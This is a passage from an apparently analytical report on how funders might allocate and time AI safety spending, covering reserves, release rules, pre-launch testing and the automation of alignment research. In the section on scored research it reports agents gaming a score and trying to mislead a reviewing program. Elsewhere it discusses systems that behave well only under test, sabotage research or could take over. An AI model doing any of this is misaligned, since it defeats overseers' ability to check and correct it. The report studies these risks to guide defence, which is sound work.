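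Information also has to arrive while the funder can still act on it. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that the chance to learn more before acting is an extra reason to hesitate over an irreversible choice, such as building on wild land. A society that waits can still build next year, but once it has built, it can't restore the land after learning how much it was worth. Comparing building now with never building leaves out the value of keeping the choice open. A funder is in a similar position, because it can spend its reserve later but can't recover a grant that has been spent.

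### Paying for a project in stages

Companies use the same idea when they pay for research. In 1981 the economists Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman analysed projects that a sponsor funds in stages and can abandon along the way. The usual lesson is to run the cheap, informative stage first and stop if it fails.

For example, a company might spend $1 million on a trial with an even chance of success, and then $10 million on a factory for a product worth $16 million if the trial succeeds. If it had to commit the whole $11 million at the start, it would expect to lose $3 million. If it can cancel the factory after a failed trial, it expects to gain $2 million. The $5 million difference is half the cost of the factory, because the company has an even chance of not having to build it.

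The two AI risks differ from a project of this kind if failure at the first stage means extinction. Any money saved by waiting to fund second-stage work until the world has passed the first stage would then be worthless, because nobody would be left to spend it. Research already done on the second stage would be just as useless. The first risk therefore equally lowers the value of waiting and of starting now, and gives no reason to prefer either. In the company's case, by contrast, a more doubtful trial makes it more important to wait before building the factory.

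A reserve can therefore help in only two ways. The funder may learn something before spending it, or later work may be more effective because researchers will have better tools and be able to study the dangerous systems.

Holding money back can save some of it if the first failure is recoverable. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that an AI-assisted attack will kill a million people and frighten governments into permanently banning stronger systems. If that happened, a foundation that had set aside $100 million for research on those systems could spend it on something else, perhaps on protection against another attack. On average, holding the money back would save $10 million. This is a modest advantage, and the same attack might also wipe out much of the foundation's investments.

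The ordinary logic also applies to individual research projects, because a funder survives a failed experiment and stays solvent. A funder can pay for a trial of a safety method on a small model and cancel the expensive trial on a large one if the first goes badly. The small trial is worth its cost only if its result predicts the large trial's result reasonably well, and the experiments on larger models showed that it sometimes doesn't.

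### When holding the money is better

Suppose the funder with two approaches holds both units until somebody finds out which one works. If the reserve is still usable, the chance of passing the second stage is 84 percent instead of 71. If it isn't, nobody has done any work at all, and the chance is only 50 percent. Let q be the probability that the funder can't use the reserve in time. Holding is better when

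0.84 × (1 − q) + 0.50 × q > 0.71,

which is true if q is below 39 percent.

The funder should hold both units only if q is below about 30 percent. If q is between 30 and 50 percent, the funder should spend some now, divided evenly between the two approaches, and hold the rest. At 39 percent, for instance, holding one unit and spending the other gives almost a 72 percent chance, about one point better than holding both or spending both. Above 50 percent, the funder should spend it all now.

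How much risk a reserve can bear depends on what the funder expects to gain by waiting. The table compares only the two extreme plans.

| Situation | Spend now | Hold, if usable | Hold if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two approaches, one works | 71% | 84% | 39% |
| Four approaches, one works | 61% | 84% | 67% |
| Two approaches, later evidence right 80% of the time | 71% | 77% | 24% |
| Two approaches, later work twice as productive | 71% | 96% | 55% |
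| Right approach already known, later work twice as productive | 84% | 96% | 26% |
| Two approaches, three more units coming anyway | 96% | 98% | 34% |

The more approaches there are to choose from, the better it is to wait, because money spent now has to cover all of them. In the last row, a reserve gains only two points even if nothing goes wrong, because other people will already be paying for work on the right approach. (The row assumes that their money arrives whether or not the reserve is usable.)

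A funder who expects that much money later can also make better use of some of the early money by spending it on the first stage. The earlier plan for two early and three later units put 1.14 early units on the first stage and 0.86 on the second. Holding the 0.86 until the right approach is known gives an overall survival of about 91 percent, compared with about 89 percent if the funder spreads it over both approaches now. The reserve still helps, but most of the first-stage work has to be done before it is released.

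Gan's models of AI regulation suggest that ignorance may sometimes do less harm than these examples imply. The paper on allocating computing power compares a regulator who already knows how safety research works with one who has to fix each use's share before finding out. In the cases tested, committing early makes the outcome only slightly worse, unless safety work also speeds up capabilities. If that is right, a regulator would gain little by postponing the choice. However, safety research always gives some protection in this model, whereas half the money in the two-approach example is wasted. Which description is more accurate probably depends on the research field.

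The paper on risk ceilings finds a higher cost of not knowing how productive safety research will be. It considers plans that limit both the monthly danger and the total delay, and that must stay within both limits even if research turns out to be unproductive. Gan's plan for doing this costs customers 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. If regulators knew that research was as productive as the paper's fitted estimate, the cheapest plan of the same type would cost 4.1 percent. If research were less than 57 percent as productive as that estimate, no plan could stay within both limits. Measuring the productivity of safety research before setting the limits could therefore save customers a great deal, since they would otherwise pay for protection they may not need.

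### What can make a reserve unusable

The interval may be too short to spend the reserve well. One forecaster quoted earlier put a 30 percent chance on getting from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year. If a foundation needs a year, that 30 percent takes up most of the 39 percent chance of failure the example allows. When the interval is long enough, the chance of anything else going wrong would have to be below about 13 percent.

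Money may also stop buying influence. If a lobbying reserve lost a quarter of its effectiveness each year, the rate Cook and Corlouer guessed for influence, it would be half as effective after about 2.4 years. In the two-approach example, one unit used well equals two units split, so holding the reserve any longer than that would be worse than spending it now. In the middle of a crisis, a foundation could easily find that ministers no longer return its calls because companies a thousand times richer are also lobbying them.

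Some work takes a long time however much money is available. A funder can't hire forty experienced researchers in a month if nobody has trained them, and a secure laboratory takes time to build. Funders can partly solve this problem by paying for the slow preparations now and holding back only the money whose use can be decided late.

Suppose there is a 45 percent chance that the two units will be unusable, because neither approach has a team that could use the money quickly. Holding everything then gives a 69 percent chance of passing the second stage, which is worse than spending it all now. But if the funder spends 0.4 of a unit keeping a small team going on each approach, and this lowers the chance of an unusable reserve to 20 percent, the chance of passing rises to about 76 percent. The small teams keep both choices open, and they may also find out which approach works.

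In the example, holding the reserve is still better than spending it now if the funder is sure that more than half of it will remain usable. If the funder could spend only a tenth of it in time, as Cook and Corlouer assumed for a six-month warning, the chance of passing would be 55 percent, compared with 71 percent from spending the money now.

### Testing a system before launching it

Holding money in reserve is one way to keep a choice open. Another is for a developer to finish a dangerous system but delay its launch while people test it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models such a delay as part of a larger study of when to pause.

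In the model, AGI exists but its developers have not yet launched it. A successful launch would cure ageing and raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400, while a failed one would kill everyone. Waiting lets researchers make the system safer, quickly at first and then more slowly, but people keep dying of ordinary causes. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, and gives somewhat less weight to years in the distant future and to years added to an already long life.

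The planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is. Its starting risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. The average is 50 percent, the same as the second risk in the base case, but here the risk is very uncertain. Safety work lowers the risk over time, and researchers run a test each time it has fallen by another fifth. The probability that the system fails the test equals its current risk.

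After each test, the planner updates the probability of each starting risk and decides whether to launch or wait. Before the first test, safety work has lowered the average risk from 50 to 40 percent. The author calculates that a pass would lower the planner's estimate to 24 percent and a failure would raise it to 64 percent.

Bostrom finds the best policy numerically, working backwards from the end in steps of about 18 days. He compares it with the best single launch date for a planner with the same uncertainty but no tests. These are the results for four of the eight scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Once AGI exists, safety improves rapidly for 1.3 years, more slowly for the next five, and then by 2 percent a year. The percentage in each label is the yearly rate of improvement during those five years. Launch times are averages, counted from when AGI first exists.

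| Scenario | Launch without tests | Launch with tests | Risk without tests | Risk with tests | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI now, 5% a year | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
| AGI now, 10% a year | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
| AGI in 5 years, 10% a year | 1.50 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.71% |
| AGI in 20 years, 10% a year | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

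(Bostrom's appendix says the seven risks apply when AGI first exists. The results for later arrivals only fit if they apply before the preceding years of safety work.)

Testing delays the average launch in four of the eight scenarios and brings it forward in the other four. In the second row, a planner without tests waits more than six years because the system might be terrible, while a planner with tests can launch much sooner if the system keeps passing. The average risk at launch rises by 1.5 points, but fewer people die waiting. Expected value rises in every scenario, as it must when the tests are free, because the planner could always ignore them.

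The benefit comes from varying the wait from system to system, which a fixed date cannot do. In the first row's scenario, the average wait is 1.4 years if the starting risk is 1 percent and 8.9 years if it is 99 percent.

Still, the gains are small. Bostrom says this is partly because the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. In the first scenario, the planner gets three tests in about the first 20 months, and the fourth comes at about six years. A system with a 20 percent risk passes four times in five, so such tests mostly separate very dangerous systems from the rest. He adds that real tests could also show researchers what to fix, a benefit the model leaves out.

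In other ways the model makes favourable assumptions about testing. A dangerous system that recognised tests and behaved well until launch would pass far more often than it should, and each pass would make the planner more confident. The launch risks of 15 or 20 percent also depend heavily on counting only people who are already alive, and someone who cared about future generations too would presumably wait longer. The idea that carries over to a funder is to decide in advance how to respond to evidence, instead of picking a date. Bostrom warns that even this is useful only if the people in charge let the results change what they do.

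### Learning by using AI and learning by waiting

In the two-approach example, the answer becomes known without anyone having to look for it. In reality, it may become known only if somebody uses the technology or pays for research, and economists who model AI regulation disagree about what society should do in that case.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about AI's risk as time passes, however little it uses AI. If AI is going to cause a disaster, it could happen at any time, so each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming. Suppose the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 50 percent and, if one is coming, its hazard rate is 0.2 a year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to 27 percent.

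Different parts of the economy can adopt AI at different times, and some that have adopted it will be unable to stop using it if a disaster strikes. The best policy is therefore to adopt AI gradually, starting where it could do the least damage, and usually to speed up only when a disaster has become unlikely.

In this model, if the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. A disaster would do more harm because the technology would be more powerful. And when the benefits keep growing quickly, a short delay gives up little compared with the benefits still to come. Private companies adopt the technology too fast because they don't bear all of the damage.

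Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms appear only when people use AI, so people learn nothing about them by waiting. His model has two periods, and the more widely people adopt AI in the first, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second.

To see the difference, suppose that using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that it does damage of 3 if it turns out to be harmful, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. A society that could never learn anything should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 33 percent. If it learns by using AI and can stop afterwards, it should adopt AI fully even when the chance of harm is as high as 49 percent, because the second period benefits from what it learned in the first. If it can't stop, it should adopt AI fully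 at once only below 21 percent. (These figures follow from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 draft. The draft's printed threshold for the reversible case has a minus sign where the payoffs give a plus.)

So the two models lead to opposite advice when harms appear only in use and people can undo adoption. Gans would speed up adoption, while a planner who believed that time alone would reveal the harm would delay it. The models differ less when adoption is irreversible, because Gans also finds a reason for caution there, although some early use may still be worthwhile for what people learn from it.

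Both models assume that society survives the disaster and can respond to it, so neither covers extinction. Gans has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. The assumption of survival fits the first stage fairly well, because small frauds and failed attacks may reveal a danger before anybody does irreparable damage. It fits the second stage badly if the first clear sign of a hostile superintelligence is that people have already lost control, because they might not survive to apply what they learned. Evidence about the second stage therefore has to come mainly from weaker systems and controlled tests, which need early funding.

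*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that decides how far to develop or deploy a technology and can never go back to a lower level. Both kinds of learning happen at once, since the company learns more as the level rises and as time passes. It may know more than the regulator, and it cares relatively less about harm to others or more about its own gains. The regulator has to write a rule without knowing how the company learns or exactly what it wants.

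The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may go by each date. The regulator sets the cap where it would stop if it were running the project itself with only the information it has, and moves the cap as it learns more. Below the cap, the company may do as it likes without tax or penalty.

A company that stays below the cap probably has a good reason, such as a worrying finding or a wish to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives later. Since the company is keener on the technology than the regulator is, anything that makes the company hesitate should make the regulator hesitate too. The cap limits the company when it wants to go further than the regulator would. No other rule gives the regulator a better result in the worst case.

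*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a related paper in which learning comes only from use, reaches a slightly different rule: a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experimentation. The speed limit has a further advantage when time also brings information and the technology has a finite number of levels. Of the rules with this worst-case guarantee, it is then the only one the regulator will never have reason to replace, whatever happens. However, the model has only one company, so it doesn't include a rival in another country that ignores the cap.

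### How to write a release rule

A reserve needs a rule, set in advance, for when to spend it. Otherwise the funder will have to invent one between the earlier risk and the larger one, when there may be little time to think and everyone who wants the money will be arguing for it.

The rule should specify what evidence would release the money and where the money would then go. One good condition is that a method still works on a model ten times larger than the one its inventors used, in tests they didn't design. One such result will rarely be enough, because a fairly dangerous system often passes in Bostrom's model. A condition like "when the field is more mature" is too vague, because reasonable people could disagree about whether it had been met.

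The condition can be something short of certainty. In the two-approach example, a funder who has to spend both units should put both on one approach once that approach is at least 70 percent likely to be the right one. Below 70 percent, some of the money should go to the other approach.

Whether to wait for more evidence is a separate decision. A funder who has no idea which approach works would gain 13 points by finding out next month, and would lose 21 if the reserve became unusable. That funder should keep waiting only while the answer is at least one and a half times as likely to arrive in the next month as the reserve is to become unusable. A funder who is already 70 percent sure has less to gain by waiting and more to lose, so the answer would have to be 2.3 times as likely. At 90 percent, it would have to be nine times as likely, and in most cases the funder should already be sending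 out the money.

The reserve should also have a final date for spending it. Bostrom describes how a pause on AI could go on forever without anybody choosing a permanent one. Each time the launch date arrives, people think "not today" and choose another date. The people in charge may also always be healthy and young enough to prefer waiting. A reserve could go unspent in the same way, since waiting a few more months will usually bring better information. The safest default is therefore to spend the money on the final date unless somebody makes a case for keeping it, and to allow only short extensions.

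AI might advance faster than the funder expected, so it is better to tie the deadline to a milestone as well as a calendar date. For the two units, the funder might give the whole reserve to one approach when the reviewers put its chance of working at 70 percent or more. If they haven't done so by the end of next year, or by the day a leading company reports that AI does all its coding, whichever comes first, the funder would divide the money equally. Equal division gives a 71 percent chance of passing the second stage, compared with 50 percent if the reserve is left unspent.

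The people with the best evidence about how to use the reserve often have the most to gain from a particular decision. *Robust Technology Regulation* points out that scientists and private laboratories may know the most about a technology's dangers but have little reason to report them honestly to a regulator who would stop their work. A team that hopes to receive the reserve should therefore supply evidence but not judge it. The reviewers who judge it should have no stake in either approach, and they need access to unpublished results and enough technical knowledge to understand them.

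The people who decide when to release the held-back money also need the authority to act quickly. A board that meets twice a year could use up a third of an 18-month interval before its first discussion. The funder can name a few people in advance, with substitutes, and let a majority of them release the money within days.

Finally, the people holding the money must still want to follow the rule when the time comes. Koh and Sanguanmoo require this of their regulator after every possible history, including those the rule was supposed to prevent. A funder can apply a rough version of the test by imagining the final date with no clear evidence, a nervous board and an approach that somebody powerful dislikes. If the board would probably overrule the reviewers, the funder should change the rule now or spend the money while it is still sure to do some good.

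## Decide how much of the later problem to leave to AI systems

One reason to hold money back is that researchers will have better tools later, and AI may be the most powerful of them. A funder who expects this can concentrate on the first stage, helping developers make the first highly capable systems trustworthy so that those systems can do most of the safety research for their successors.

The strategy fits if the first risk is losing control of roughly human-level systems and the later risk is losing control of superintelligence. It fits much less well if the first risk is misuse, because a world can survive years of misuse without producing any AI that should be trusted to do research.

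### The case for handing the work over

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sets the goal of building AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that this can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the AI researcher, which could then help with the rest. They might also be able to build the AI researcher even if they couldn't build the superintelligence.

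People who work on making AI more capable already think this way. They expect to automate their own research before building a superintelligence, and hardly anyone expects humans to design one by hand. Carlsmith fears that capability research, once automated, will advance quickly while safety research is still limited by a small number of slow humans.

In his version, people can keep checking the work and step in only when they find a problem. Bolder versions hand all the work to AI, on the grounds that it only has to be as capable and trustworthy as the researchers it replaces, for as long as the job lasts. Each generation of AI then has to confirm that the next can be trusted, and the risks add up. If each of ten successive hand-overs has a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 18 percent.

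Four premises have to hold for the strategy to work:

- The systems are trustworthy enough not to sabotage the research or hold back their best work.
- They are good at safety research, and not only at making AI more capable.
- There is enough time and computing power to use them before much stronger systems arrive.
- People can tell their good results from their bad ones.

Carlsmith thinks humanity has a real chance of meeting all these conditions, but finds failure on any of them "unfortunately plausible". One condition can fail while the others hold. For example, an honest and brilliant AI researcher is of little use if it arrives only three weeks before superintelligence.

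### Critics who want alignment first

Some critics think the plan puts the steps in the wrong order. Leahy and others wrote in 2024 that people have to achieve alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively (quoted in Carlsmith, *AI for AI safety*). They say such plans never explain how anyone solves the problem, beyond saying that the unaligned AIs will help.

As of early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, held that humanity should not attempt alignment until it has enhanced human minds, for example by uploading them to computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence built any time soon would almost certainly doom humanity. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, they want a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms.

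These critics are right if any system clever enough to be useful is also clever enough to take over. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" where AI can greatly improve safety research but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He admits that the sweet spot may not exist, or that developers may pass through it too fast to benefit. Better computer security and monitoring would widen it by raising the level of ability a hostile system needs to take over.

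Inside the sweet spot, the objection about order is much weaker, because a system that can't take over doesn't have to be perfectly aligned to do good research. But the objection applies again when the research is finished and somebody has to decide whether to launch a successor that could take over, because nobody will get to correct the research if it is wrong.

Capability researchers don't face this difficulty. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* observed that they can measure progress by revenue or chip production and can try again after a failure. The reader concluded that capability research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. Carlsmith had already argued that difficulties in judging AI's work will slow capability research too, so companies have a commercial reason to solve them. He concedes that the solutions might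 come too late.

### Research that can be scored

The 2026 experiments are mainly evidence about whether AI is good at safety research. The results are favourable when the AI has a score to improve.

Chen and colleagues, whose agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, also compared the agents with human researchers. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip. A method's score was an average over three to five tests, but it fell to zero if the method failed to improve on any one of them. For the comparison, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. All of them had at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on one of the behaviours.

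The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and so couldn't improve them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and probably owed something to luck. Cost may be the more important difference, since an agent used about $4 of model time an hour and the researchers were paid $150.

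Wen and colleagues report a larger margin on a single problem, training a strong model with only a weak model's judgments. Their nine agents recovered 97 percent of the lost performance in five days, more than four times as much as two of the researchers had managed by hand in seven. The whole effort cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour including computing. (The improvement that vanished on Anthropic's full-scale system came from another of the agents' methods.)

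In the experiment closest to the second stage, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 agents to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to nearly the safety score of the released model. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on an index of general capability, compared with 158 for the model it was training. A weaker system therefore made a stronger one safer, as the strategy requires. But the capability gap was tiny, and the stronger model had already received some alignment training. Humans had also chosen the ten behaviours to fix, so the experiment can't show whether AI would notice a danger that nobody had thought to measure.

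It also cannot show that safety research would keep up with capabilities. An agent that trains for 30 minutes at a time can fit at most 96 runs into 48 hours. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when AI works on a task for days, and they worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. If each run took three days, 96 consecutive runs would take more than nine months, over half of an 18-month interval.

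There is also some evidence about whether AI systems can be trusted. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. No cheating attempt became a reported result. However, the count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. The agents also weren't trying hard to hide, and a system intent on sabotage would be a much harder test.

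### Research that needs judgment

Most scientific questions don't come with a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI agent handles such questions. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model time, additional computing for experiments and full internet access. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

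The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started well, with ideas much like those of the human authors, but then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as discoveries. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

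The revision stage matters most for a hand-over. The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers also found many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of changing the research. In this case the checking worked reasonably well, but the agents didn't know how to act on the criticism.

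A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways, which makes a fault in the original software a less likely explanation. But the experiment produced only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models. A funder should treat the result as a description of mid-2026, since the strategy depends on what AI can do when the interval begins.

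The companies' own accounts are more optimistic. In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. The claim is self-reported, and Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page safety and capability report doesn't mention it. Even if the figure is accurate, a funder can learn little from time saved in producing a model about whether AI can make the next one safe. The saving may be evidence that the interval is getting shorter.

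The contrast between these experiments would probably not surprise Carlsmith. He divides research into work that improves a numerical measure, ordinary science, and conceptual work, which people can judge only by thinking about it. He expects conceptual alignment research to be the hardest to automate. He proposes automating experimental alignment research first and using it to develop better ways of checking the rest.

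### Convincing mistakes

Whether that plan works depends on how many hidden judgments the experimental part contains. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that it contains a great many. The paper argues that even if the AI systems doing the research have no hidden aims and don't deliberately sabotage it, the research could still persuade everyone that a dangerous system is safe.

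Safety research ultimately produces an estimate of how likely the next system is to be dangerous. Researchers can't measure this directly by giving the system a chance to do catastrophic harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how much it reveals. If people tend to misjudge this, training AI to win their approval will teach it to make the mistakes they don't notice.

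AI may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. In most sciences, later experiments would expose such an error, but in AI safety the first clear evidence of it might be a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues therefore conclude that AI must do these hard-to-check tasks well the first time.

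They also worry about how people combine evidence. Suppose a system has an even chance of being dangerous, and then ten studies all clear it. Each study would wrongly clear a dangerous system one time in five. If the studies are independent, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to about one in ten million. But if there is a 5 percent chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would clear anything, the remaining risk is almost 5 percent, slightly worse than after two independent studies. These numbers are this report's own. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share an assumption because they were trained on the same data.

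This argument weakens the case for leaving everything to AI, because more AI labour produces more research to check without making people better at checking it. It doesn't show that automated research will fail, and nobody has measured how often such errors would survive review. Human research has the same weakness to some degree. Kirgis and colleagues describe two occasions when NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them.

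### What this does to the division of money

For the funder with two early units in the base case, suppose that people working without AI would do three more units during an 18-month interval. AI could speed up this work, but it could also shorten the interval by speeding up capability research. The table is based on a steady rate of safety work until the second stage begins.

| What AI speeds up | Interval | Later units | Early units for the first stage | Chance of surviving both |
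|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 months | 3 | 1.14 | 91% |
| Safety research, 4 times | 18 months | 12 | 2 | 97% |
| Both, 4 times | 4.5 months | 3 | 1.14 | 91% |
| Safety 2 times, capability 4 times | 4.5 months | 1.5 | 0.39 | 85% |
| Capability only, 4 times | 4.5 months | 0.75 | 0.02 | 81% |

The division of money depends only on how much AI speeds up safety research relative to capability research. If AI speeds up both equally, the funder should divide the money as though AI did neither. If it speeds up capability research more than about four times as much as safety research, the first stage should get none of the early money. Expecting AI to be very good at safety research therefore justifies concentrating on the first stage only if AI will also speed up safety research more than it shortens the time available.

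The AI Futures Project's 18-month figure already includes the speed-up from AI doing much of the capability research. A funder who uses this figure for the interval should not shorten it again, because that would count the speed-up twice.

The table's figures also depend on all four premises being true. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is only 41 percent. If all four are true, AI provides 12 later units. If any is false, the later work achieves nothing, because people have too little time to do it. At 80 percent per premise, the best plan puts only 0.08 of the two early units on the first stage, compared with about 0.5 at 90 percent and about 1.1 at 95 percent.

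A funder can be fairly optimistic about AI systems' ability to do the research and still have good reason to spend most of the early money on superintelligence. The best split depends heavily on what happens if the hand-over fails. If people could still do three useful units on their own, the first stage should get at least 1.14 early units, however doubtful the premises are.

First-stage work has an additional benefit here because it helps create the trustworthy researchers. In the example with 80 percent for each premise, raising the first to 90 percent would add about 0.8 percentage points to overall survival. But a failed hand-over could be harmful if it convinced people that a dangerous system was safe. This risk, which the example leaves out, strengthens the case for early second-stage work.

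### Second-stage work that cannot wait

The work to leave for later is the kind AI already does cheaply, such as trying hundreds of training methods against a failure that people know how to measure. One human hour in Chen and colleagues' experiment cost as much as almost seven hours of work by Wen and colleagues' agents, including computing. Some other second-stage work should start now, even if AI systems turn out to be excellent researchers.

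Agreements between states are the clearest case of work that AI can speed up only in part. Carlsmith expects AI to help governments find acceptable deals and design ways of verifying them. But ministers still have to trust the advice, legislatures have to ratify the agreement, and inspectors have to get into the buildings. Faster negotiation does little to shorten these steps. Carlsmith also thinks early attempts at restraint may make later ones easier, because governments get practice and set up the necessary equipment.

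Any agreement that limits capability research but permits safety research will need a way to tell them apart. Gan cites work showing that outsiders can detect large amounts of computing, and that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or just running one. It is harder to distinguish safety research from capability research, and some genuine safety research also improves capability. If diplomats have to wait for AI to solve this problem during a 4.5-month interval, they probably won't have a treaty in time.

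Institutions also need to exist before the interval begins. Somebody must have the authority to reject an AI-written safety assessment that a company wants to accept, and enough independent staff to find the assessment's faults. AI researchers also need computing power, which their employer could otherwise use to serve customers or build a stronger model. In Gan's reference case, capability research gets ten times as much of a company's computing power as safety research. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. A binding commitment of this kind will be much harder to get once companies are using all their chips to race each other.

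Methods for checking AI-produced research also have to be ready before anyone relies on it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of completed projects and seeing whether they reach the right conclusions, or having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them. They also suggest testing whether non-experts can judge difficult work with AI's help, using questions whose answers experts already know.

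These tests need material that takes years to accumulate. Alignment is a young field with few finished projects, and a published result soon becomes useless as a test because the next model may have learned it in training. A funder could pay research groups today to delay publishing some results and to keep full records of their work, including dead ends, because no amount of AI labour during the interval could recreate those records.

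How much effort to put into checking depends on how much it would raise the chance of a successful hand-over. In the example where each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true, moving a tenth of an early unit from direct second-stage work to checking is worthwhile if it raises the chance that people can judge the results from 80 to at least 87 percent. That seems achievable while so few people work on the problem. Moving half a unit would not be worthwhile in the same example, because even perfect checking would leave the other three premises in doubt.

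## Choose when to slow development

Besides allocating money and researchers' time, a planner may be able to choose when to slow AI development. A government, or a company with a lead over its rivals, can slow it for a while, either before the first stage or in the interval. The total delay is limited, so a month used early is not available later. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, which Gan adopts, the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The leader therefore has about twelve months of delay to use.

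Suppose a year of delay in the base case gives researchers time for two extra units of work. If the same research protects against both dangers, a year's delay before the first stage cuts both hazards to a quarter of their original levels and raises the chance of surviving both stages from 45 to 82 percent. A year's delay between the two stages can lower only the second hazard, so it raises that chance to 76 percent. Research done between the stages would have to be 44 percent more productive to match the earlier delay.

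If the first danger is misuse, and research on one danger doesn't help with the other, both units of work should go to the second stage no matter when people do them. The chance of survival is then 76 percent whether the delay comes earlier or in the interval, so even a small gain in productivity by the interval is a reason to save the delay until then.

These figures leave out the danger during the year of delay. People keep using the AI systems they already have, and other things can go wrong in the meantime.

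### How long it pays to wait

In 2021 Damon Binder derived a simple rule for this trade-off, which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* summarises. In his model, people can launch a superintelligence whenever they like, and until they do, they face a constant background hazard from everything else that might end civilisation. A successful launch ends that danger, and a failed one kills everybody. The chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting lowers the first and raises the second, so people should wait as long as the chance of success is growing by a larger percentage each year than the yearly risk from the background hazard.

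If the launch risk falls at a steady rate g, and the background hazard is λ, people should stop waiting when the launch risk reaches

λ / (λ + g).

If a launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, and the background hazard is 1 percent a year, people should wait about 17 years, until the launch risk is 9 percent. The table gives the author's own calculations for other background hazards.

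| Background hazard a year | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 38 years | 0.9% | 95% |
| 1% | 17 years | 9% | 77% |
| 2.5% | 9 years | 19% | 64% |
| 5% | 4 years | 32% | 55% |

Above about 10.5 percent a year, waiting doesn't pay at all.

The risk from natural disasters is too small to justify hurrying AI development, though what other people are doing may justify it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* puts the natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, so a year of delay adds about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Its rough guess is that a year of alignment research would reduce the risk from AI by about one percentage point.

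When two AI risks come in sequence, the first is likely to be the largest part of the background risk. A 10 percent risk spread over 18 months is about 7 percent a year. If all of it is state risk, and the world stays exposed to it while researchers make the second stage safer, the best wait is only two years, which leaves the launch risk at 40 percent. If half of it is step risk, waiting adds 3.5 percent risk a year, and the best wait is six and a half years, which brings the launch risk down to 25 percent. If the first danger is over, the background risk might be as low as 0.1 percent a year, and people could wait for decades.

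It is therefore best to slow development before the first danger begins or after it has ended, rather than during it. This is hard to do because criminals will keep using the weaker systems even after those systems stop being the main threat.

Faster safety research makes the tradeoff less severe. If researchers did two units a year, as in the earlier examples, they would cut the second-stage hazard by three quarters each year. Even with a background hazard of 7 percent, people should then wait a little under two years before launching, and the launch risk would be about 5 percent.

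The rule also shows how safety research might backfire. A government that fears a war may put its own chance of destruction at 1 percent a year, while the hazard for humanity is 0.1 percent. It would launch at a risk of 9 percent, although everyone else would be better off if it waited until the risk was below 1 percent. If somebody published a method that lowered the launch risk from 12 to 8 percent, the government might launch immediately, and humanity could be worse off than without the method.

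### Slowing everything down

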